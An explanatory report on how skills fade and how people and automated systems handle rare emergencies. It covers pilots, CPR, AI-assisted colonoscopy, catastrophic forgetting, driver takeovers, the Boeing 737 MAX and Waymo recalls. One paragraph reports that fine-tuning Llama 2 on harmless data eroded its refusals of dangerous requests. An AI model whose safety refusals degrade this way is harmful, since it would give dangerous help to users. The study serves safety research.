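Experts probably lose less than this. About a third of the accuracy results came from laboratory tasks, where the loss grew faster than in real-world tasks, by an extra 0.11 standard deviations a month. Pilots also keep flying between checks and have repeated the main drills for years, while a laboratory volunteer may learn a task in an afternoon and never do it again. There is little evidence on long gaps, since only 14 of the 493 in Tatel's main analysis lasted more than a year. The length of the gap explained only about 14% of the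 variation between accuracy results, so it is a weak guide to how fast any particular skill will fade.

The loss also looks smaller than it is because people relearn quickly, often during the test itself. The average of ten golf putts can hide a bad first attempt if the other nine are good. A patient whose heart has stopped needs good chest compressions from the start, so a test of an emergency skill should score the first attempt separately.

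When people had some opportunity to use a skill during the gap, they lost accuracy more slowly, by 0.06 standard deviations a month. Tatel counted earlier tests as opportunities, so a proficiency check may preserve a skill as well as measure it.

Individual practice may be an inexpensive way for crews to prepare for a joint session. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, trained 27 teams of three students to handle a simulated oil-rig explosion. The students came back after an average of 73 days. Teams lost less skill if their members first ran a mission alone, controlling all the workers, boats and helicopters themselves. Running a team mission first did not help individual performance in the same way, perhaps because each team member handled only one part of the job. The students had only five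 hours of training, so the result may not hold for experienced crews.

### What airline pilots keep and lose

Some of a pilot's skills fade faster than others. In 1971, Robert Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The trainees had kept most of their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls, but they had forgotten many of the procedures.

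Airline pilots fly regularly, but computers do much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Each pilot flew in a simulator with a colleague who carried out instructions but did not offer advice or point out problems.

The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. On arrival at the airport, they strayed off course in only one of 96 hand-flown segments. They missed 18 of 96 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They did worse when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flying conditions. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that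 shows which way to move the controls, turned off.

Navigation was a bigger problem. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which follows the route automatically, so the pilots had to use radio beacons. All had learned this method, but none still practised it. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they still knew how to work the equipment, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four read out a lower altitude from the chart but did not descend to it. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made no errors.

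The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument faults, without telling the pilots. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked another altimeter, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, as on Air France flight 447, 15 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but eight pilots set it off at least four times, one of them 13 times. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training did no better. Their practice may have covered only a few familiar faults.

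During the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills as long as they follow what the computer is doing.

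That explanation is plausible, but the study tested the pilots only once, so it cannot show how well they navigated ten years earlier. An inattentive pilot might always have been a poor navigator. Wandering attention can also leave a pilot unready to take over at a given moment, even if their skills are intact.

In *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a study for the FAA, Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) had 24 pilots fly from Phoenix to Los Angeles in a simulator. Eight were current, eight had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight had been away for 12 to 24 months. Knowledge of how the flight computer and the autopilot's modes work together seemed to fade more than knowledge of basic flight controls or of the terrain around Phoenix. Pilots who had been away longest gathered information, combined it and made estimates slightly less often. Planning and communication held up better.

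Time away did not explain all of the pilots' difficulties. Half of the 24 pilots had trouble programming and checking a holding pattern, and current pilots did no better than the others. The groups were small and most of the tasks were ordinary ones, so the study provides little evidence about how pilots returning from a long break would manage an emergency. Lubold and colleagues also found that pilots' accounts of what they had done did not always match what they did, so a pilot's own sense of being rusty is an unreliable way to decide when a refresher is due.

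American recency rules already set different limits for different flying skills. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months. Their results suggest that airlines should give most of their extra practice to navigation and diagnosis. Desktop simulators may be enough for this practice, which would reduce the time needed in expensive moving simulators.

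### Short and frequent practice in resuscitation

Resuscitation skills are hard to retain because many people who learn them seldom or never use them. Tatel cites a 2014 study in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certification. The American Heart Association's basic life support certificate is valid for two years.

In a Canadian trial published in 2019, Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned hospital staff to practise CPR on a mannequin every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. The sessions were short and took place at work, and the mannequin gave immediate feedback. After a year, 58% of those who had practised monthly gave excellent CPR, compared with 26% of those who had practised every three months, 21% every six months and 15% once a year. Marilyn Oermann and colleagues had earlier found that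 six minutes of practice a month was enough to maintain nursing students' skills.

The share of people who performed excellent CPR was more than twice as high with monthly practice as with practice every three months, a much larger difference than the straight-line calculation would suggest. But the monthly group also practised more in total, so the trial cannot show whether twelve short sessions are better than the same number of minutes in one day. The trial also measured performance on a mannequin, not patients' survival.

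Short sessions suit CPR because it is a small set of actions that one person can practise in a corridor. A crew cannot rehearse a double engine failure in six minutes, though a pilot could use that time to practise the steps that must be done from memory.

### Doctors who work with AI

AI assistance may weaken skills even in people who keep working. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and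 22.4% of 648 patients after.

In the later period, the doctors still did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI, so simple lack of practice is an unlikely cause. A change of habit seems more likely. Zhou cites an experiment in which people's eyes moved less over the image when AI was marking it. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the marks may keep searching less widely when there are none.

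The patients in the earlier and later periods may also have differed, because Budzyń's team did not randomly assign them. The team also did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but that should have raised the detection rate. After the team adjusted for such differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period. The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts.

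The results with AI switched on are harder to explain as lost skill. Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* gives a detection rate of 25.3% with AI, lower than the doctors' rate without it a few months earlier. Either the software only partly made up for a loss of skill, or something else, such as the mix of patients or the workload, lowered detection overall.

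Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
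|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI. For the experienced doctors, the estimate is consistent with a fall of up to 24% in the odds, so a modest loss of skill is possible but one as large as in Poland is unlikely. The comparison is imperfect because the Norwegian measure left out the smallest polyps.

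*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at one Japanese centre, also found no decline in unaided detection. The doctors used AI in some rooms and not in others, which may have kept up their habit of searching. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East object that doctors in the study found fewer invasive cancers with AI than without it, and suggest that the software's marks draw attention to trivial growths. The Japanese team replies in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small (16 cancers with AI, 31 without) and that the cancers averaged 2 cm across, too large for AI to make much difference. This dispute is about distraction while the software is on, which could harm patients even if doctors lose no lasting skill.

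Budzyń and two colleagues, replying to letters about their Polish colonoscopy study, call it hypothesis-generating. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) similarly concludes that existing studies do not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is. One of the letters about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), recommends regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. These records would be useful even if the Polish result turns out to be wrong, because a hospital that measures only assisted performance would not notice a loss of skill until the software failed.

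### How neural networks forget

A neural network can lose skills when developers train it further, but not through disuse, because its parameters stay the same however long it goes without an emergency.

Let θ be the parameters and *L*_new(θ) the average error on the new training examples. The gradient, ∇*L*_new, is the direction in which that error rises fastest, so each training step moves the parameters a small distance η the opposite way:

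θ ← θ − η∇*L*_new(θ)

The same step changes the error on an old skill, *L*_old, by approximately

Δ*L*_old ≈ −η ∇*L*_old(θ) · ∇*L*_new(θ)

The dot product of the gradients for the old and new skills is positive if they point in broadly the same direction, in which case learning the new skill also improves the old one. If the gradients conflict, the dot product is negative and the error on the old skill rises. When the new data contain no examples of the old emergency, nothing in training corrects this, and the damage can build up over thousands of steps.

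A neural network can lose what it has learned when it is trained on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to a digit, then trained it only on adding two. It soon began to get the add-one sums wrong. The orbit model that Internò and colleagues trained further on stars of a single mass lost knowledge in a similar way.

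The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. If λ is the share of old examples, training minimises

*L*(θ) = (1 − λ)*L*_new(θ) + λ*L*_old(θ)

Replaying a small amount of earlier training data can be enough to preserve a model's skills. In 2022, Thomas Scialom and colleagues taught language models eight new tasks in sequence, and replaying 1% of the earlier data preserved most of the models' existing abilities. In 2024, Adam Ibrahim and colleagues reported that 5% replay worked well when a model moved from one collection of English text to another, but they used 25% for a move from English to German.

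Those results concern average performance, and random replay can easily miss a rare emergency. Suppose an update uses a million examples, 50,000 of them old ones picked at random. If the emergency made up one in a million of the old examples, the update would have about a 5% chance of including it even once. Developers therefore have to choose rare cases deliberately, as instructors do when they put an engine failure into every check.

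Refusing dangerous requests is a skill that AI models rarely use, because most users never make such requests. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 2, small by today's standards, on ordinary, harmless instructions. Afterward, it gave clearly harmful answers to 16% of dangerous test requests, up from 0.3%. Adding examples of safe refusals to the training made the increase smaller but did not eliminate it. The model's developers would have had no reason to expect harmless examples to cause this, and testing it on ordinary tasks would not have revealed the problem.

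How much a model forgets when it learns a new task also depends on the type of training. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on example answers when both improved performance on the new task by the same amount. They attribute this to reinforcement learning's tendency to settle on a solution close to what the model already does.

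A model may still have some of the skills it seems to have forgotten. Suhas Kotha and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model could seem to lose an ability after further training, but that translating the request into another language brought part of it back. The training had affected when the model used the ability more than it had affected the ability itself. People who relearn a skill within a few attempts have probably kept much of it too. But a skill that has to be recovered first is little help in an emergency if the first attempt has to be right.

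Developers can save a copy of a model's old parameters, test the new version on every past emergency, and restore the old version if the new one does worse. Airlines can't do this with pilots, so they have to schedule refreshers by the calendar. Developers have to time a model's rehearsal to its updates, and a model they retrain every week may need the old emergencies in every batch. A model left unchanged for a year keeps its skills without rehearsal, though its surroundings may have changed.

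## When the machine hands the emergency to a person

Developers cannot train a machine for every emergency, so many automated systems pass the difficult ones to a person. A partly automated car sounds an alert for its driver to take the wheel, and a driverless taxi sends a question to a support centre. In both designs, someone who was not doing the task a moment earlier has to handle the hardest part of it.

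### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is a problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper that deals mainly with industrial plants. Her argument runs as follows:

- Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator.
- The operator then gets little practice, and loses both fine control and knowledge of how the process behaves.
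- The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one.
- The operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running.

It follows that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people so rarely have to step in.

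Recordings from ordinary roads partly support the claim that people get the hard cases. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers in cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. Only 6,206 remained after they removed turns, lane changes, stops at red lights and unclear cases, so drivers also take over for many routine reasons. In a separate review of 749 safety-critical takeovers, 43% involved a car rapidly closing on the vehicle ahead. In about 30% of those, the vehicle ahead was visible on video, but the car's data omitted it, included it late or did not match the video. The recordings do not show why, but a car cannot warn its driver about a hazard it has not detected.

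Bainbridge also doubted that people can watch for rare faults. She cited experiments in which even motivated people could not keep their attention on a quiet display for more than about half an hour. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) describes simulator studies in which drivers behaved similarly. As automation increased, they looked at the road less and turned to other activities, such as watching a DVD, though they paid more attention in heavy traffic.

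The evidence on lost skills is mixed. The Boeing 747 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study were better at flying by hand than at navigating. But they were very experienced, and Bainbridge had warned that the first people to supervise automation would be relying on skills from their years of manual work. The study cannot show how pilots without that manual experience would do.

### From the alert to the first action

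A driver who receives a takeover request has to notice it, look at the road, understand the situation, decide what to do and act. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on this process. They measure takeover time from the request to the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10%. An earlier meta-analysis they cite found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

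Some experiments show which steps slow a driver's response. Drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual alert and 1.88 seconds when the car added a vibration, which made the alert easier to notice. In another study, young drivers took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, where they had more to understand before acting. Understanding and deciding are hard to time separately because neither produces a visible movement.

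A handover timed for the average driver would give slower drivers too little time. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that drivers in a simulator needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control when nothing was urgent. At 120 km/h, a car travels 63 metres in the shorter time and 857 metres in the longer.

Some cars give far less warning than even a quick driver needs. In road tests of two cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that the request to take over came about half a second before the car left its lane.

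### Holding the wheel and driving well

A driver who has started steering after a takeover may not yet be back in control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) analysed two simulator experiments to find out when driving settles down after a takeover. Merat and colleagues studied the same question on a simulated motorway, where the automation switched off either every six minutes or when the driver looked away from the road for ten seconds.

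| What the driver has achieved | Time needed |
|---|---|
| First deliberate steering or braking (average across studies) | 2.72 seconds |
| Steady speed and steering, in the experiments that Gruden and colleagues analysed | 8 to 10 seconds |
| Feeling "stable", in three other studies that Gruden and colleagues cite | 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds |
| Steady position in the lane, according to Merat and colleagues | 35 to 40 seconds |

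The studies used different roads and measures, so the rows are not stages of one process. Together, they still suggest that a driver who responds in under three seconds may then drive poorly for several times that long. Drivers in the motorway study steered more steadily when the automation switched off at regular intervals, but emergencies do not happen at regular intervals.

Research summarised in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers who knew more about their surroundings put their hands back on the wheel sooner but did not reliably drive better afterwards. Gruden and colleagues describe an earlier study in which some drivers pressed the brake and then did nothing else to avoid a collision.

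The real-road recordings show how the danger develops after a takeover. If *s* is the gap to the vehicle ahead and *c* is the speed at which it is closing, the time to collision is *s*/*c*. If the driver brakes so that *c* falls at a rate *b*, the time to collision changes at the rate

−1 + *sb*/*c*²

The time left before a collision keeps falling until the car's braking deceleration *b* exceeds *c*²/*s*, where *c* is the closing speed and *s* is the gap. A car closing at 10 metres per second on a vehicle 30 metres ahead has three seconds left, and that time starts to increase only if the driver brakes at more than 3.3 m/s². If the driver waits one second, the gap shrinks to 20 metres and the threshold rises to 5 m/s².

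Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The handover itself may not have caused the danger, because drivers often take over when a situation is already getting worse, and brakes take time to work in any car. But these drivers were responsible for watching the road throughout, and many began braking or steering before the system switched off, so a driver who had been reading would probably do worse.

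### Four seconds in the Boeing 737 MAX

When Boeing assessed the safety of the 737 MAX, it relied on pilots to respond quickly. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor that measures the angle at which the wings meet the air. False readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

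Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it. According to ThePrint's *Only 4 seconds to respond?*, Indonesian investigators found that the company had allowed pilots one second to recognise the problem and three to react.

Boeing had pilots test the failure in a simulator, but the test was too easy. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that engineers moved the stabiliser without simulating the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. In the accidents, the sensor also set off the stall warning and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. The test pilots therefore had one clear symptom, while the accident crews had several that pointed to different checklists.

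Other evidence showed that four seconds was unrealistic. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed took three minutes and 40 seconds to stop MCAS, with help from a third pilot. *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (AIN, 2019) quotes the committee's chairman as saying that, even after the crash, the FAA concluded that 99 out of 100 crews would react successfully within ten seconds.

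A correct diagnosis can come too late if the machine has already made the aircraft hard to fly. The Ethiopian crew found the right switches and apparently used them to cut power to the stabiliser. But MCAS had already left the aircraft badly out of balance, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the nose up. The flight data suggest that the power was back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

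The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could produce when they assume that pilots will respond correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop proper methods for checking such assumptions and to set standards for displays that show pilots what to do first. Bainbridge had advised in 1983 that automatic systems should "fail obviously", but MCAS gave pilots no signal that they needed to step in, and Boeing had left it out of the flight manuals.

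### One helper for many vehicles

Operators of driverless taxis use remote assistance, in which people at a distance respond to a vehicle's requests for guidance but do not drive it. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some of Waymo's staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, but have done so only in training. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

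Whether 70 is enough depends on how often the cars request help and how long each answer takes. The Office of Senator Ed Markey (2026) asked seven companies about this work, including how often people intervene. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey then accused the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency". The request rates in the following example are therefore invented.

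If each of the 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour and each answer takes a minute, the cars make 50 requests a minute and keep 50 assistants busy on average. If the requests are independent, the number of busy assistants varies by about √50, or seven, so it rarely reaches 70. With 70 assistants, by the standard queueing formula, only about one request in 200 has to wait.

Now suppose that a power cut puts out the traffic lights in a city with 1,000 of the cars, and each of them asks for help after every ten minutes of driving. Prompt answers would need about 124 assistants. With only 70, the cars have to wait for an average of *w* minutes, where

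1,000/(11 + *w*) + 2,000/(61 + *w*) = 70

The left side is the number of requests the two groups of cars make per minute, and the right side is the number the assistants can answer per minute. Solving for the wait gives about 12 minutes. Roughly 870 cars would be waiting at any moment, and if the assistants answered in order of arrival, about 340 of those cars would be in places that still had power.

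Demand has grown only two and a half times, but the wait has grown from almost nothing to 12 minutes because the requests now share a cause. Waymo had this kind of backlog during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025.

More staff would help but would cost more. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) mentions that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles. At that ratio, this fleet would need 1,000 assistants, and 950 of them would be idle on an ordinary day. Making the cars request help less often would be cheaper. If the cars in the blackout needed help only every 30 minutes, the original 70 assistants could just about keep up.

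The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that stopped robotaxis can block one another, so assistants may also need to free particular cars first. Smith adds that a power cut could take down the wireless network, and then no number of assistants would help.

### What each fallback demands of the machine

Keeping people in practice requires the least from the machine, which only has to let them do the work themselves when conditions are safe. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or train in a simulator where that is impractical. Practice preserves skill, but a driver who has just looked up still has to work out what the traffic is doing.

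Handing over earlier gives the driver time to find out what is happening. Liang and colleagues use the warning times recommended in earlier studies to calculate an average of 2.65 seconds for the takeover, plus another six seconds to spare. At 120 km/h, the car would have to recognise almost 290 metres in advance that it was about to reach its limits. It can do that for roadworks marked on a map, but not for a hazard it has failed to detect. Drivers may also take very early warnings for false alarms.

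A car that can stop safely by itself does not need a person to respond quickly. To do this, it must recognise that it cannot continue, choose a suitable place and get there, possibly with a damaged sensor. Engineers call the result a minimal risk condition. Smith wants the industry's definition to set a minimum standard, so that a car that pauses in a lane of moving traffic would not qualify. A stop that is reasonable for one car can block a street when hundreds of cars do the same. Aircraft cannot stop this way because they have to keep flying until they can land.

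Removing the human fallback is the most demanding option, because the machine must handle events its designers did not foresee, and the developer needs evidence that it can. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge saw no alternative to a reliable automatic response. She argued that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. The same reasoning applies when a pedestrian steps out two seconds ahead of a car, because the average driver needs longer than that to take over. In slower emergencies, a car can start moving to a safe stopping place while it signals for help, so that a late response delays the trip instead of causing a crash.

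## How automated systems have behaved in real rare situations

The most detailed public record of how automated systems cope with rare situations comes from Waymo's driverless taxis, because the company must answer to American regulators when something goes wrong. Much of the record consists of recalls, formal notices to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that a product has a safety defect. Waymo owns its cars, so it can usually fix a fault by sending them new software. The filings contain Waymo's own explanation of each fault, and are good evidence of what the software did and when, but weaker evidence of how often it happened.

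### Dark traffic signals

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic signals across the city. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the cars sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm their choice before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

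Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors at a hearing that the cars managed well at first, The Voice of San Francisco reported. By evening, they were sending more requests than the assistants could answer promptly, and cars stood at junctions waiting for replies. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Waymo later told the California Public Utilities Commission that at the peak of the outage, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not continue without outside help. Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so many must have stopped more than once. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on, so staff had to fetch a car after fewer than 64 of the stops. Even so, the stops add up to at least 53 hours of stationary cars on streets that were already jammed.

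Some of those cars were in the way of emergency crews. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told the commission this happened in a "small number of instances". Crews needed the company's hotline for emergency services to get the cars moved. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and in at least one case a crew waited 53 minutes for an answer, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo blamed the surge in requests for the hotline delays too, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

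In the first days, outside experts suspected that the power cut had disrupted the mobile network and cut the cars off from their assistants. Waymo's later explanation of slow replies fits the figures, though a patchy network could have contributed to the delay. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. Each car was doing what Waymo had designed it to do, but the designers had not allowed for a thousand cars requesting confirmation on the same evening.

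In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Jain said Waymo can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals. This should prevent the same backlog, but not problems from other events that affect many cars at once. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that holiday gridlock in July 2026 held Waymo's cars in San Francisco for so long that some ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours.

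### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside such a bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side while children were getting off. NHTSA opened the first federal investigation with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

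In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to two pieces of software that worked badly together. Its cars already had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus, and it would then drive on to clear the road.

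Engineers found the cause in October and installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. The correction makes the vehicles prioritize staying still for the bus over getting out of its way. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The company reported no collisions and linked 12 police citations to the fault.

School districts counted more incidents, with 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's buses have cameras that catch drivers who pass illegally, but Atlanta's reports depended on somebody seeing the car, so we can't tell from the totals which city had the bigger problem.

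Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of Austin's incidents happened after Waymo told the district in a 5 November letter that software updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the correction yet, because Waymo did not finish installing it on all its cars until 17 November. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined and said it believed the fixes were sufficient.

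An official quoted by School Transportation News lent Waymo seven school buses of different makes and a parking lot for a four-hour test. He said the cars committed another two or three violations afterwards.

A case on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

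The November correction could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped and was waiting. It had also sent the assistant the right question. Asking a person protects against software errors only if the person's answer is more reliable than the software's and the car has some way to catch a wrong answer. If the software is uncertain about a school bus, the car could stay where it is until the lights go off, whatever the assistant says, though it would sometimes wait behind an ordinary parked bus.

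On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the recall had worked. It had found that most of the incidents it knew of happened after 17 November 2025, when every car had the correction. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total confidential and has not concluded that the correction failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

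A majority of incidents after the correction does not show that they became more frequent, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the correction, while the period since has included about nine months of school. If, hypothetically, there were 20 incidents before the correction and 21 after, the monthly rate would have fallen by more than three-quarters. If all 21 happened by the following March, it would have fallen by only about half. In either case, the recall did not end the problem, and the January incident shows that at least one of the later violations needed a different remedy.

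### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway incidents are stronger evidence that a correction failed. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars identified closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo found that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both.

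The company stopped using freeways again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. New software made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave the zones higher priority, and slowed a car when it detected that it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed in late June. At the end of July, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Bay Area freeway trips would follow within days.

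By autumn, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. Recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Another car tried to overtake police who were slowing all traffic on a freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars' repeated entry into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere.

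On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that one press report gave the number as 3,871, which is the figure from the earlier freeway recall. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents. At the end of November, it was still working on a permanent fix.

Eleven incidents in about six weeks do not show whether the summer software helped, since that depends on how many closed lanes the cars met and drove around correctly. But the software was clearly not good enough. Closures vary in their layout, signs, cones and vehicles, so a fix that works for the spring layouts can still fail on others.

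### A police officer out of view

Waymo filed a second recall the same day, over intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver who had just seen an officer hold up a hand would normally keep waiting if a truck passed between them. Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November, too recently to judge whether it works.

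### Floods

Waymo had clearly considered floods, since a flooded street was one of the scenes it used to demonstrate its simulator in February 2026. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but still drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

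The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from faster roads when the risk of flooding was high. When it recalled 3,791 vehicles in early May, it was still developing a permanent fix. A restriction like this can take effect within hours and does not require the car to make better decisions, but the company has to predict where flooding will occur.

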